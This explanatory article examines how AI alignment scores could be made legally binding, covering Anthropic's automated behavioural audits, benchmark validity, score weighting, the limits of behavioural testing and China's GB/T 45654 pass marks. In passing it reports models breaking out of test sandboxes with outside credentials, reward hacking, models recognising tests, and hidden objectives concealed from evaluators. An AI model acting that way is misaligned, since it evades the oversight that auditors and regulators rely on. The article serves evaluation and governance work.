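# Making AI alignment scores enforceable: incentives, binding duties and the role of audits

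## What an alignment score is, and what it would mean to enforce one

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their builders, their users and the people they affect want them to. An alignment score is a number that summarises how often, or how badly, an AI system departs from expected conduct in a set of tests. The tests typically check whether the system helps with crimes, deceives people or goes beyond what the user authorised. Developers (the companies that train AI models and release them or use them internally) publish such scores for their own models, and outside firms publish rankings.

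A good alignment score can win a developer customers and a reputation for care, but a bad one seldom triggers a penalty. Making a score binding would mean treating a system that fails roughly as the law treats a car with bad brakes, which the owner must repair or keep off the road. Whether that could work for AI depends a good deal on what the score is and where it comes from.

### How a system card reports behaviour

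A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are a single model under two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 200 pages, and its broadest measure of the model's conduct comes from what Anthropic calls an automated behavioral audit.

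To score a model, Anthropic starts with a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions. An AI investigator plays out each scenario with the model under test. The investigator writes the standing instructions, plays the users, and supplies tools, some of them connected to real but isolated computers. It can also rewind a conversation and try another line. In some scenarios the model is asked to help with misuse such as fraud, in some it has an opportunity to misbehave on its own initiative, and others are routine work. Each model goes through about 4,100 of these sessions. An AI judge reads every session and scores it on several dozen dimensions, each up to 10. On "misaligned behavior", the catch-all dimension, a high score means the model went along with a harmful request or did something undesirable unprompted. The published score is the average over all the sessions, and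 lower is better.

Anthropic ran the tests for this card and used one of its earlier models, Claude Mythos 5, to judge the answers. Claude Mythos 5 was also one of the two investigators, and the other was a variant of it without safeguards.

The resulting number is harder to interpret than a percentage. The judge scores each session on nearly every dimension, relevant or not (a conversation about personal finance gets a mark for harmful sexual content), so the average depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. The average also combines how often a model misbehaves with how badly. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of an earlier card, puts Claude Mythos Preview at about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. On a scale like that, the average over 4,100 sessions would rise by 0.09 if 41 sessions went from the best mark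 to the worst, or if 369 sessions each went one point worse, though a regulator would hardly want to treat those two models alike.

Other scores are easier to interpret because they measure how often a model does a specific thing. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), most of which could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But the 5.2 models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, which Anthropic concedes makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

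In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It cooperated more readily with misuse and more often accepted claims of authorisation it could not check. Anthropic reported the regression in the executive summary and released the model. Mythos 5.1 could not fail the audit, because its score was compared only with those of other models and not with a pass mark, the value a score must reach for the system to count as compliant.

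### A score of 88 against a pass mark of 90

Suppose a test scores a model by the percentage of scenarios in which it keeps to the conduct expected of it. Unlike on Anthropic's test, a higher score is better. The pass mark is 90, and a developer's new model scores 88. What the developer may do next depends entirely on where the pass mark is written down.

The score might be an entry in a public ranking. A testing firm publishes the 88 and lists the model below the line. The developer can retrain the model, attack the method, ignore the score, or advertise a different ranking. Real rankings leave plenty of room for this, because a company can do badly on one criterion and well on another, then advertise only the good result. The Frontier Hazard Tracker of Gray Swan, an AI security company, compares leading models on 17 criteria, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*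 gives some of the results. Rates of reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was among the best at resisting attacks through planted instructions, which succeeded 2.3% of the time.

Suppose a hospital group adopts the score of 90 as a purchasing preference and, when it scores bids, gives five extra points out of 100 to any bidder whose model reaches it. With a score of 88, the developer doesn't get those points. It can make up for them by cutting its price, or it can give up this customer. The developer may lose more money than many fines would take, but it has not broken any obligation.

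If the hospital group instead writes the 90 into the contract as a score the developer promises to deliver and maintain, then a score of 88 is a breach. The group can demand a repair, withhold payment or terminate the contract, depending on what the parties agreed. The developer can ask the hospitals to waive the term, and they probably will if they need the software badly enough. The developer may still sell the identical model at 88 to everyone else, because it promised the 90 only to the hospital group.

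Under a licence condition, a regulator permits the developer to offer the model only while it scores at least 90. If the model scores 88, the developer may retrain and retest it, appeal, or withdraw it, but may not lawfully carry on as before, even if its customers would accept the lower score.

The ranking and the purchasing preference are incentives. An incentive rewards a good score or penalises a bad one, but leaves the developer free to accept the bad score. The contract term and the licence condition make the score binding, meaning that failing it is a breach of law or contract that someone has the power to act on. Enforcement is the use of that authority to detect the breach and to compel correction or impose a sanction. The size of the reward or penalty does not determine whether a score is binding. But if a regulator can only impose a fixed fine of $100,000, a developer with a profitable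 model may pay it every year as a cost of business, and the licence condition then differs from an incentive mostly in name. A power to order correction or suspend sales removes that option.

Enforcement gives developers more reason than incentives do to withhold bad results. Anthropic chose to report in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that, when tested as an agent using tools and without the extra safeguards that customers get, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. (It also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate.) A developer that expected a fine for such a result would have good reason to leave it out, or not to run the test. So a binding score can't depend on the developer's candour in the way that today's system cards do.

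### The six parts of a binding score

The licence condition can give the score of 88 legal consequences only if six things are in place, each of them easy to overlook.

1. A duty holder, meaning a named company that has to reach the mark. This is less obvious than it sounds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold with two sets of safeguards, and other companies build their own products on models like these. If the licence names none of them, 88 describes a model that nobody has to repair.
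2. A defined test, down to the version and the configuration of the system. Anthropic added new scenarios and measures to its audit for the 5.1 release. It also found that Fable 5.1, which hands some blocked requests to older models, measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. A rule that merely required 90 on "an alignment test" would let the developer shop for a version that yields 90.
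3. A pass mark. Without one, the developer's duty ends when it has run the test and published the 88, and customers decide for themselves whether 88 is bad. Numerical pass marks for AI conduct do exist, in Chinese standards for generative AI services.
4. A verifier who can establish that the 88 is true without taking the developer's word for it. Today, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the situation, outside assessors who get non-public access usually get it through bespoke contracts, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. With no verifier at all, a developer holding an 88 can report a 90.
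5. Someone who decides disputes. The developer will argue that the judge misread some sessions or that a scenario was unfair, and it will sometimes be right: while Anthropic was drafting the Mythos 5.1 card, it found a bug in an evaluation and had to correct a comparison. If nobody has authority to settle such an argument, the developer can keep it going for as long as the model is on sale.
6. A sanction, such as an order to withdraw the model, a suspension, a fine or damages. A rule without one has the force of a voluntary pledge like the White House accord of September 2026.

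Without a duty holder or a pass mark, a score is only information that buyers may or may not act on, which makes it an incentive. A rule that lacks a verifier, a decider or a sanction is still a rule, but nobody can enforce it. Without a defined test, the rule has no fixed content to enforce. The invented public ranking has three of the six parts, since the testing firm supplies a test and a pass mark and checks the result itself. It still binds nobody, because no developer has a duty to the firm to score 90.

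### Evaluation, audit, certification and inspection

Verifying a score is a separate job from the testing that produces it, so the name "automated behavioral audit" can be confusing. Anthropic ran an evaluation, which is a test that produces evidence about a system's behaviour or abilities. An audit is an independent examination of whether a claim is true or a stated standard is met, and it ends in a finding that others can rely on. Someone auditing the 88 might run no new scenarios, but would check whether the developer ran all of the old ones, whether it quietly discarded any, whether it tested the same model it sells, and whether a human reader would agree with the judge. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most capable AI systems to verify developers' safety and security claims and assess the companies' practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information.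 They grade the confidence that an audit can give on four AI Assurance Levels.

The Mythos 5.1 card includes a review that resembles an audit but wasn't independent. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The review described the draft as accurate. Its criticisms concerned what the chapter included and left out; for example, the list of blind spots didn't mention the thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic published the review and replied to it. All this is more than most companies would do, and like an audit, the exercise had a claim to check, internal records to check it against and a written finding. But the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, which had already served as investigator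 and judge, so the review gives outsiders who doubt Anthropic's score little reason to change their minds.

Testing by outsiders is not necessarily an audit either. In 2025 Anthropic ran its auditing agent on OpenAI's models as well as its own, but that was an evaluation by a rival company. During the work on Fable 5.1, an external partner noticed that the model had exploited a hole in the partner's sandbox in one of thousands of trials, reading files it should not have had. A follow-up search showed that Fable 5 had done the same earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught this and its internal evaluations did not, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders test. Still, the partner was studying the model, whereas an audit would check whether Anthropic had arrived at its published scores correctly.

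Certification follows a test or an audit: a certifier issues a document stating that a product or an organisation meets a standard, usually for a limited period. The effect of a refusal depends on who requires the certificate. If the law requires one for sale, a refusal keeps the product off the market. If nobody does, the developer only misses out on a logo for its website.

Regulatory inspectors have public authority to demand records, enter premises or order a test without the company's consent, and they can use what they find to open a case against it. In the running example, the evaluation produced the score of 88. An auditor might confirm that score or find that the true figure is 84. If it is 84, the certifier declines to certify, and the inspector can require the developer to hand over the transcripts and explain itself.

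### Binding the score, the process or the promise

Lawmakers and buyers who want to use such a number must also choose which of three quite different duties to impose on the developer.

They can make the score itself binding. Then 88 is a breach however careful and honest the developer was, just as a car with bad brakes fails its inspection even if the owner services it every month. This is the strictest choice and the one that depends most on the test, which can have blind spots. Anthropic says its own audit has limited coverage of very long sessions and of several AI agents working together, that most of its sessions are in English, and that flaws in a simulated setting can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

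A more cautious lawmaker might regulate how the score is produced. The developer would have to run the test by a stated method, keep the transcripts, give the verifier access and publish the result. Under this rule, a developer that honestly reports a score of 88 complies, while one that gets 92 by deleting the hardest scenarios is in breach. Such a duty can remain workable even when there is considerable doubt about what the score means. However, a developer could follow every step and still release a badly behaved model.

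A statute or contract can also hold a developer to its own commitments. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that says which risks the company tests for and what it will do at which results. If the framework promises not to release a model that scores below 90, releasing one that scores 88 breaks the promise, and the statute or contract can make that breach grounds for legal action. But the developer chooses what to promise. If it promises only to "take test results into account", no score puts it in breach, and a company that expects to score 88 can lower its threshold of 90 beforehand.

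A dispute from November 2026 shows how much depends on who interprets the promise, though it concerned the pace of AI research at Anthropic rather than the alignment score. One threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a doubling of the company's rate of AI progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that the evidence could not rule out a doubling, citing an estimate of 1.88 times with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The same post reports that one day after the release, Anthropic declared the threshold met after all in an update to its S-1 (the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public in the United States). Anthropic cited its expectations for future models, since the policy covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects. Its first judgment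 is defensible, because 1.88 is less than 2. But Anthropic both wrote the threshold and decided whether its model had crossed it, and a critic who disagreed could object publicly but had no power to change the decision.

In that episode, the company had a stated commitment and a numerical threshold, but nobody outside it had the authority to decide the dispute. Other cases may have different gaps. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act among the regimes its compliance documents serve, so developers of these models already have some legal duties. Which of the six parts exist today for the conduct of AI systems, and does any one regime apply all six to the same model?

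## Choosing a measure that can carry a duty

The defined test has to come first of the six parts, because a pass mark, a verifier and a sanction all depend on it. Researchers have already built many tests of AI conduct, but most were designed to compare models or discover unexpected behaviour. A test can do both well and still be a poor basis for a fine.

### What the developer with the 88 could fairly ask

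Before accepting a penalty, a developer whose model scored 88 against a pass mark of 90 can reasonably ask what property the test measured, whether the model would score 88 again on the same test, whether a different judge would give the same answers the same marks, and whether a model at 88 does more harm than one at 90. These questions need more precise answers when a developer can lose its licence over a score than when the score only determines its place in a ranking.

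Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after, and AI researchers have addressed it inconsistently. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models, found that only about half of the articles discussed validity and nearly all had at least one weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites the same review's finding that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also warns that a benchmark can produce the same score every time while omitting much of what it should cover.

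Safety is harder to define than skill at arithmetic. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks measure things that depend on values and context, so scoring them consistently takes more work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed explicitly tied their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. A regulator who adopted one of the others would be enforcing its creators' own idea of safety.

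### Refusal rates

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford University, includes a test called HarmBench with 400 prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour. Two language models mark the answer to each prompt on a five-point rubric, and the leaderboard averages the marks.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used results from 81 models to examine whether that average measures one thing, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. HELM Safety has three other datasets that might measure refusal, but nearly every model passes nearly every prompt in them, so they can't separate good models from mediocre ones. The pass rate on HarmBench was 67%, which left enough variation to study.

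If a single tendency determined the results, one number per model, together with facts about each prompt such as its difficulty, should predict which prompts the model passes. Stewart and colleagues tested this by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them with statistical models fitted to the rest. The best version with one number per model had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. A version with three numbers, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, lowered the error to 0.258 and predicted better in all five repetitions. Copyright stood apart from the other two categories. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. But even without the copyright prompts, two numbers per model predicted better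 than one.

This matters for fairness between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal, the two companies' models still differed on 13 individual prompts. When they matched the models within each type of prompt, one difference remained. A developer that narrowly failed on the overall score could therefore argue that the mix of prompts caused the failure. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower matching may also hide real differences between the companies, and they took the AI judges' marks as given. Their result supports setting separate pass marks for different kinds of request, but it doesn't undermine refusal testing itself.

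### Honesty tests

A test that checks only whether answers are true measures accuracy rather than honesty, because a speaker can be sincerely mistaken or can say something true by accident while trying to deceive. Many tests therefore measure something related to honesty that is easier to observe, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) measures it in Google's Gemini models. An AI judge gives each response a yes-or-no verdict and a severity score from 1 to 5. As a check, five people rated 73 of the responses. Their average pairwise agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.58 for the yes-or-no verdict but only 0.21 for severity. The AI judge's agreement with the raters' combined ratings was 0.78, which is encouraging, but the sample was small and the raters were not independent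 of the author.

A regulator could perhaps penalise a developer because too many of its model's responses were sycophantic, but it would struggle to do so because the responses were too sycophantic on average, since the developer could easily find a rater who disagreed.

### Compliance with written rules

A developer or customer can also write down what a model may do and test whether it obeys. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, describes one such test, NESSiE. Each test item pairs a case where the model must withhold forbidden information with one where it must supply information it is authorised to give. A program checks the answers for keywords. The joint score gives a model credit only if it handles both cases correctly, so a model that refuses everything or answers everything fails.

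A program scores the answers here, without a judge, so anyone who runs it on the same answers gets the same score. The model may still answer differently tomorrow, and a keyword search may miss a secret that the model paraphrases. The link to harm is also unusually direct. If the forbidden information is a patient's record, disclosing it is the harm, so no theory is needed to connect the score to something worse.

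Real work is more complicated than answering pairs of questions. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examines several benchmarks, including τ-bench, which puts a model in simulated conversations with customers. The model has tools to use and a company policy to follow, and it sometimes has to refuse a customer's request and propose an alternative.

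The same approach should work for the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave, but only where the wording is precise. Testers can check a rule like "never reveal the password" mechanically, but checking "be tactful" again requires judges, who disagree with one another. As with safety frameworks, developers write these documents themselves and can keep them vague.

### Automated audits

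Petri is an open-source tool that works like the automated audit in Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic has used it in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two investigator models each worked through 181 scenario descriptions, for a total of 362 sessions per tested model. Three judges scored every session, and the published figure for each dimension is an average on a scale from 0 to 1. This kind of test covers long conversations that involve tool use, where an agent has many more ways to misbehave than when it answers a single prompt.

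Petri has serious problems as a basis for penalties, however. Its averages also depend on the mix of scenarios, which Anthropic itself calls "largely arbitrary". Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced the tool, describes the catch-all dimension "misaligned behavior" as inherently subjective and reports slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. Researchers also choose freely which scenarios and dimensions to use. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment after training, kept 101 of 173 scenarios and 8 of 38 dimensions. This is sensible for research, but another team could make different choices and produce a different "misalignment score" for the same model.

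Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, showed that a score can change substantially even when the tested model stays the same. They gave the investigator different background material and measured reward hacking on a scale from 1 to 10, with 20 sessions for nearly every combination. When the investigator used an open-source codebase as inspiration for its scenarios, the average score for one pairing of investigator and tested model fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When it had records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average for another pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that kind of rise also appeared when the investigator saw only the abstract of the benchmark paper. If the law set a maximum of 3, the background material would have determined whether the tested model complied in both cases. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect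 on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions, so the problem may not extend to every behaviour. Their three judges agreed moderately well, at 0.63 to 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement. The scoring was therefore steadier than the investigation, and a regulator would have to fix the investigator's instructions as strictly as the scoring rubric.

Petri does better at comparisons. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) ran it ten times per combination on small local models and on versions of them with refusals removed. Scores on the dimension "concerning" separated the two groups almost perfectly. A regulator could therefore require a new model to score no worse than a named older model in the same batch of tests, with the same investigator and judges. The older model would have to remain available, and whatever it happened to do would become the legal standard,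 but at least the arbitrary mix of scenarios would affect both models.

Another option is to measure a single behaviour. Anthropic also publishes Bloom, a tool that generates many scenarios for a chosen behaviour and measures how often it occurs. A developer can dispute a finding such as "disabled its monitoring in 2% of sessions" session by session, which is hard to do with an average misalignment score of 0.14.

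### One label, several quantities

A lawmaker can't avoid these choices by requiring a good "safety score" and leaving the details to experts, because experts don't use the term consistently. Solanke's catalogue covers 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and records how each calculates its metrics. In NESSiE, the "Safe Score" reflects whether the model leaks forbidden information. CASTLE's "Safety Score" gives equal weight to several aspects of safety for a particular user, and MedSafetyBench has a weighted "Medical Safety Score", so a 90 on one of these doesn't indicate how a model would score on the other two.

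Refusal rates have the same problem. Depending on the benchmark, a high rate can mean that the model turned down harmful requests or that it turned down harmless ones. These examples show that such clashes exist, but Solanke did not count how often they occur across the whole catalogue.

If a statute names a benchmark, someone also has to correct the benchmark's errors and replace prompts that have leaked into training data. For most of the 195 benchmarks, it isn't obvious who would do that. Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of them as stale. Language is another limit, since 165 of the benchmarks are in English only.

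### How the weights can pick the winner

Even when the components are well defined, somebody has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the hospital group tests two models, A and B, on refusing harmful requests, on honesty and on staying within their authorisation. All the figures are invented, and the pass mark is again 90.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 96 | 84 |
| Honesty | 90 | 88 |
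| Staying within authorisation | 78 | 94 |
| Total if refusal counts for half and the others a quarter each | **90.0** | 87.5 |
| Total if authorisation counts for half and the others a quarter each | 85.5 | **90.0** |
| Total with equal weights | 88.0 | 88.7 |

Model A passes and B fails if refusal counts for half. If authorisation counts for half, B passes and A fails, and with equal weights neither passes. Nobody retested anything. Model A leads by 12 points on refusal and 2 on honesty, and trails by 16 on authorisation, so it comes out ahead whenever

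12 × (weight of refusal) + 2 × (weight of honesty) > 16 × (weight of authorisation).

If the weight of honesty is fixed at 25%, the ranking flips when the weight of refusal passes about 41%. No experiment can show whether refusal should count for 40% or 42%, because that depends on which harms matter most in a given use. A public chatbot gets many dangerous requests, while an agent with access to patient records has more opportunities to overstep. If the testing firm sets the weights, it is making a policy decision that the developer of the losing model will want to contest. A public authority would be better placed to defend that decision.

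### Can a test of behaviour verify what the law wants to know?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise an objection that would apply even to a perfectly reliable test with agreed weights.

1. Governments increasingly require reviewable evidence that AI systems have certain properties, such as the absence of hidden objectives (aims that a model pursues but conceals).
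2. People who test behaviour observe only what the model outputs.
3. A model that conceals a hidden objective throughout the test produces the same record as a model that never had one.
4. A record of good behaviour therefore cannot verify that hidden objectives are absent.

Seth and Sankarapu call the resulting mismatch the "audit gap". They rank access to a model on five levels, from its outputs alone, through documentation, to its internal workings and beyond. A law or guideline has a gap when its evidence requires a higher level of access than independent verifiers routinely get. Among their seven main cases, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has a gap that they think nobody can close with the tools verifiers now widely use. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework that covers narrower claims, comes out best.

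Step 3 is hard to dispute if the model can recognise a test or behaves well whenever someone might be watching. More tests of the same kind would not help. Step 1 is weaker because Seth and Sankarapu infer what each text presupposes, concede that their coding is partly a judgement about what verifiers ought to be able to supply, and checked only 4 of their 21 instruments against the primary text. Their first concrete example is a rule in the EU AI Act that human overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. That rule concerns what a person can understand, and a company can comply with it without proving anything about hidden aims.

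Lawmakers can also get around the argument by regulating conduct rather than its inner cause. A court can convict a driver of speeding without establishing why he sped. Similarly, a licence can forbid a model from disclosing records to unauthorised people in more than one test case in a thousand, and testers can check this from the outputs. Seth and Sankarapu accept much of this. They consider behavioural evidence sufficient for claims about bias limits, robustness and the presence of a capability, and they want legal texts to separate such claims from claims about hidden properties. Even their proposed pilot scheme starts from a claim about conduct, such as that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons.

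Enforcement also acts mostly on models that fail a test, whereas the argument is about models that pass, which may still be concealing something. If a model discloses the record during the test, the regulator has evidence of a breach, whatever the model's hidden objectives.

Still, the comparison with speeding is imperfect. Police clock drivers on public roads, whereas testers observe a model in an artificial setting, where it may be able to tell that it is being tested. A regulator who relies on the test result has to assume that the model behaves the same way in use, and a hidden objective could make that assumption false. The regulator can also use logs and incident reports to penalise bad conduct in use, but only after it has happened. Much of the law works this way, and it is tolerable for a misdirected record, where the harm is serious but limited. It is much less tolerable for help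 with a biological weapon, where the first breach may be catastrophic. So the reply works for misconduct that is frequent and visible enough to catch and correct. For rare and irreversible harms, a regulator can reasonably make a good score a condition of release, but shouldn't treat it as proof of safety.

Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But independent verifiers seldom have the access needed to run a probe, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that research on models' internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap.

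### A profile instead of a score

Vishwarupe and colleagues object to single alignment scores because behaviour depends on more than the model. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the trained model, S is everything built around it (instructions, memory, tools, the user interface) and C is the context, including the users, the task and the human oversight. In their example, two clinical systems run on the same model. Testing only the model cannot show that one answers a question about a drug interaction straight away, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medications and allergies.

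They also ran an experiment with three models, four sets of standing instructions and 180 transcripts, which two raters marked without knowing which instructions the model had received. Instructions to state uncertainty and suggest ways of checking the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average mark for helping users verify answers from 0.42 to 2.00, the top of the scale. GPT-4o's average stayed at 0.33. Each average comes from only 12 prompts, but a difference that large suggests a developer can't assume its customers' instructions will affect its model the way they affect a competitor's.

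Instead of a score, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an alignment profile with six entries:

- the level at which the developer makes its claim, from the bare model to the system in use
- the evidence about the model itself
- the evidence about its interactions with users
- the setup around the model during the tests
- the context of use
- the configurations that the evidence actually covers

"Model A is aligned" would become "model A, with these instructions and in this setting, scores 78 on staying within its authorisation".

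That is a more honest description, and a careful buyer would learn more from it than from a total of 90, but it is much harder to enforce. A licensing officer has to say yes or no, and a profile that shows A ahead on refusal and B ahead on authorisation does not settle which may go on sale. The template also lets developers answer "not measured". Vishwarupe and colleagues say that it does not prevent developers from using that answer strategically and that they did not design it for certification. If a bad honesty result carried a penalty, developers would often answer "not measured" for honesty.

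A regulator could regain some of the enforceability of a single score by making certain entries compulsory and setting a minimum for each. With a minimum of 80 on all three components, model A fails because it scored 78 on authorisation, however well it refuses harmful requests, and model B passes. The regulator doesn't need agreement on weights, but it has to justify three minimums instead of one, and each additional minimum makes it more likely that a model that deserves to pass will fail through sampling error.

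The profile also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a failure. The developer controls the model, but the hospital group may write the instructions and decide which records the model can open. It would be unfair to penalise the developer for a setup it never saw, so any minimum that binds the developer has to specify the setup it applies to. A hospital that changes the setup should be responsible for any failures that result. Specifying and testing a setup for every entry in the profile would be expensive, so a licence would probably set minimums for a few specific acts, such as disclosing a record without authorisation, and leave the other entries as information for buyers.

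## Setting the pass mark and the size of the test

A licence that sets a minimum for a specific act must specify how often the model may get it wrong and how many scenarios the tester must draw. The number of scenarios can decide who passes. Suppose the developer's score of 88 is accurate, meaning its model would behave as expected in 88% of all the scenarios the tester could draw. The model should fail if the pass mark is 90. But if the tester draws only 100 scenarios, it will pass by luck one time in three. With 1,000 scenarios, it will pass less than 3% of the time.

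China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets pass marks and minimum sample sizes for generative AI services offered to the public.

### The marks in the Chinese standard

The English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The standard sets four tests of what a model produces:

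| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content, marked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Generated content, marked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

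The 31 risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, nine kinds of discrimination, defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets. Much of this is political censorship, which most alignment researchers don't set out to measure, but the same arithmetic applies to any kind of conduct. The two refusal tests are deliberately opposed, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. The model has to pass all four tests, the assessor also checks documents and content labels, and a single failure makes the result "non-compliant".

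The company that offers the service builds the question banks that the tester draws from and must update them at least once a month. The banks must hold at least 2,000 questions for the content tests and at least 500 for each refusal test. The content questions must include at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14 risks.

Under these minimums, a model could pass while failing every question on one risk. If a risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gave forbidden answers to those 25 and no others would score 97.5%, well above the 90% pass mark. That mark also gives the same weight to an answer that promotes terrorism as to one that insults an occupation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends measuring risk as severity multiplied by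 likelihood instead of counting all failures equally. A regulator could approximate this by setting separate, stricter marks for the gravest risks, but the test would then need enough questions on each of those risks to support its mark.

### How a recommended standard gains force

The T in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended". Ignoring a recommended standard does not in itself break Chinese law, so the pass marks are binding only if another rule makes them so.

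That rule is in China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. The measures require providers to file their services with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, according to the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The introduction to GB/T 45654 lists supporting this filing work among the standard's purposes, and names services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people as its main target. Providers must file before public launch, and foreign companies are not exempt. Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* reports that Apple's service completed the process in July 2026, with its launch date still unknown. A company that misses the marks therefore risks losing access to the Chinese public, even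 though the standard contains no penalty. The system does not cover companies' internal use of AI, non-public research or overseas operations, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*.

Both the company and the regulator appear to run tests. The public accounts date from 2024, when an earlier technical document with similar pass marks applied. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave safe answers, far more than the final standard's minimum. NBC Chicago, citing the Financial Times, reports that local CAC officials then put their own questions to the model and reviewed its training data and safety processes.

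The same Financial Times report, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length, describes a failed audit. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a CAC team did the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed without a clear reason, asked its peers what might be wrong, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. This is one anonymous source, but it suggests that a company that fails faces delay and another attempt rather than a fine, and that it may have little to go on if it wants to dispute the result.

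Nobody outside the regulator can tell how often models fail. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that by 31 October 2026 companies had completed filing for 1,245 services, and another 955 applications built on filed models had gone through a simpler registration. It gives no figures for applicants that the regulator turned down or that gave up.

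Removals are better documented, but the reasons for them are mixed. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that more than 14,000 AI products were removed in the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026. Its targets included unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported action against more than 2,400 further websites and apps, with examples involving impersonation and sexual content. Mondaq's legal review of 2025, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, likewise found penalties concentrated on content safety and missing filings. None of these accounts attributes a removal to a score below 90% on the standard's test.

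CSET's translators say it is "unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures" are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models. This remark comes just after they describe the standard's detailed rules on personal and copyrighted training data, so it may apply less to the pass marks, which an official can check in an afternoon with a list of questions. Some Chinese officials also hesitate to regulate too much for fear of falling behind, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). Officials do have the power to block a launch, and large companies visibly go through the process. The public record doesn't establish whether an official would turn away an important company for scoring 89.

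### False passes and false fails

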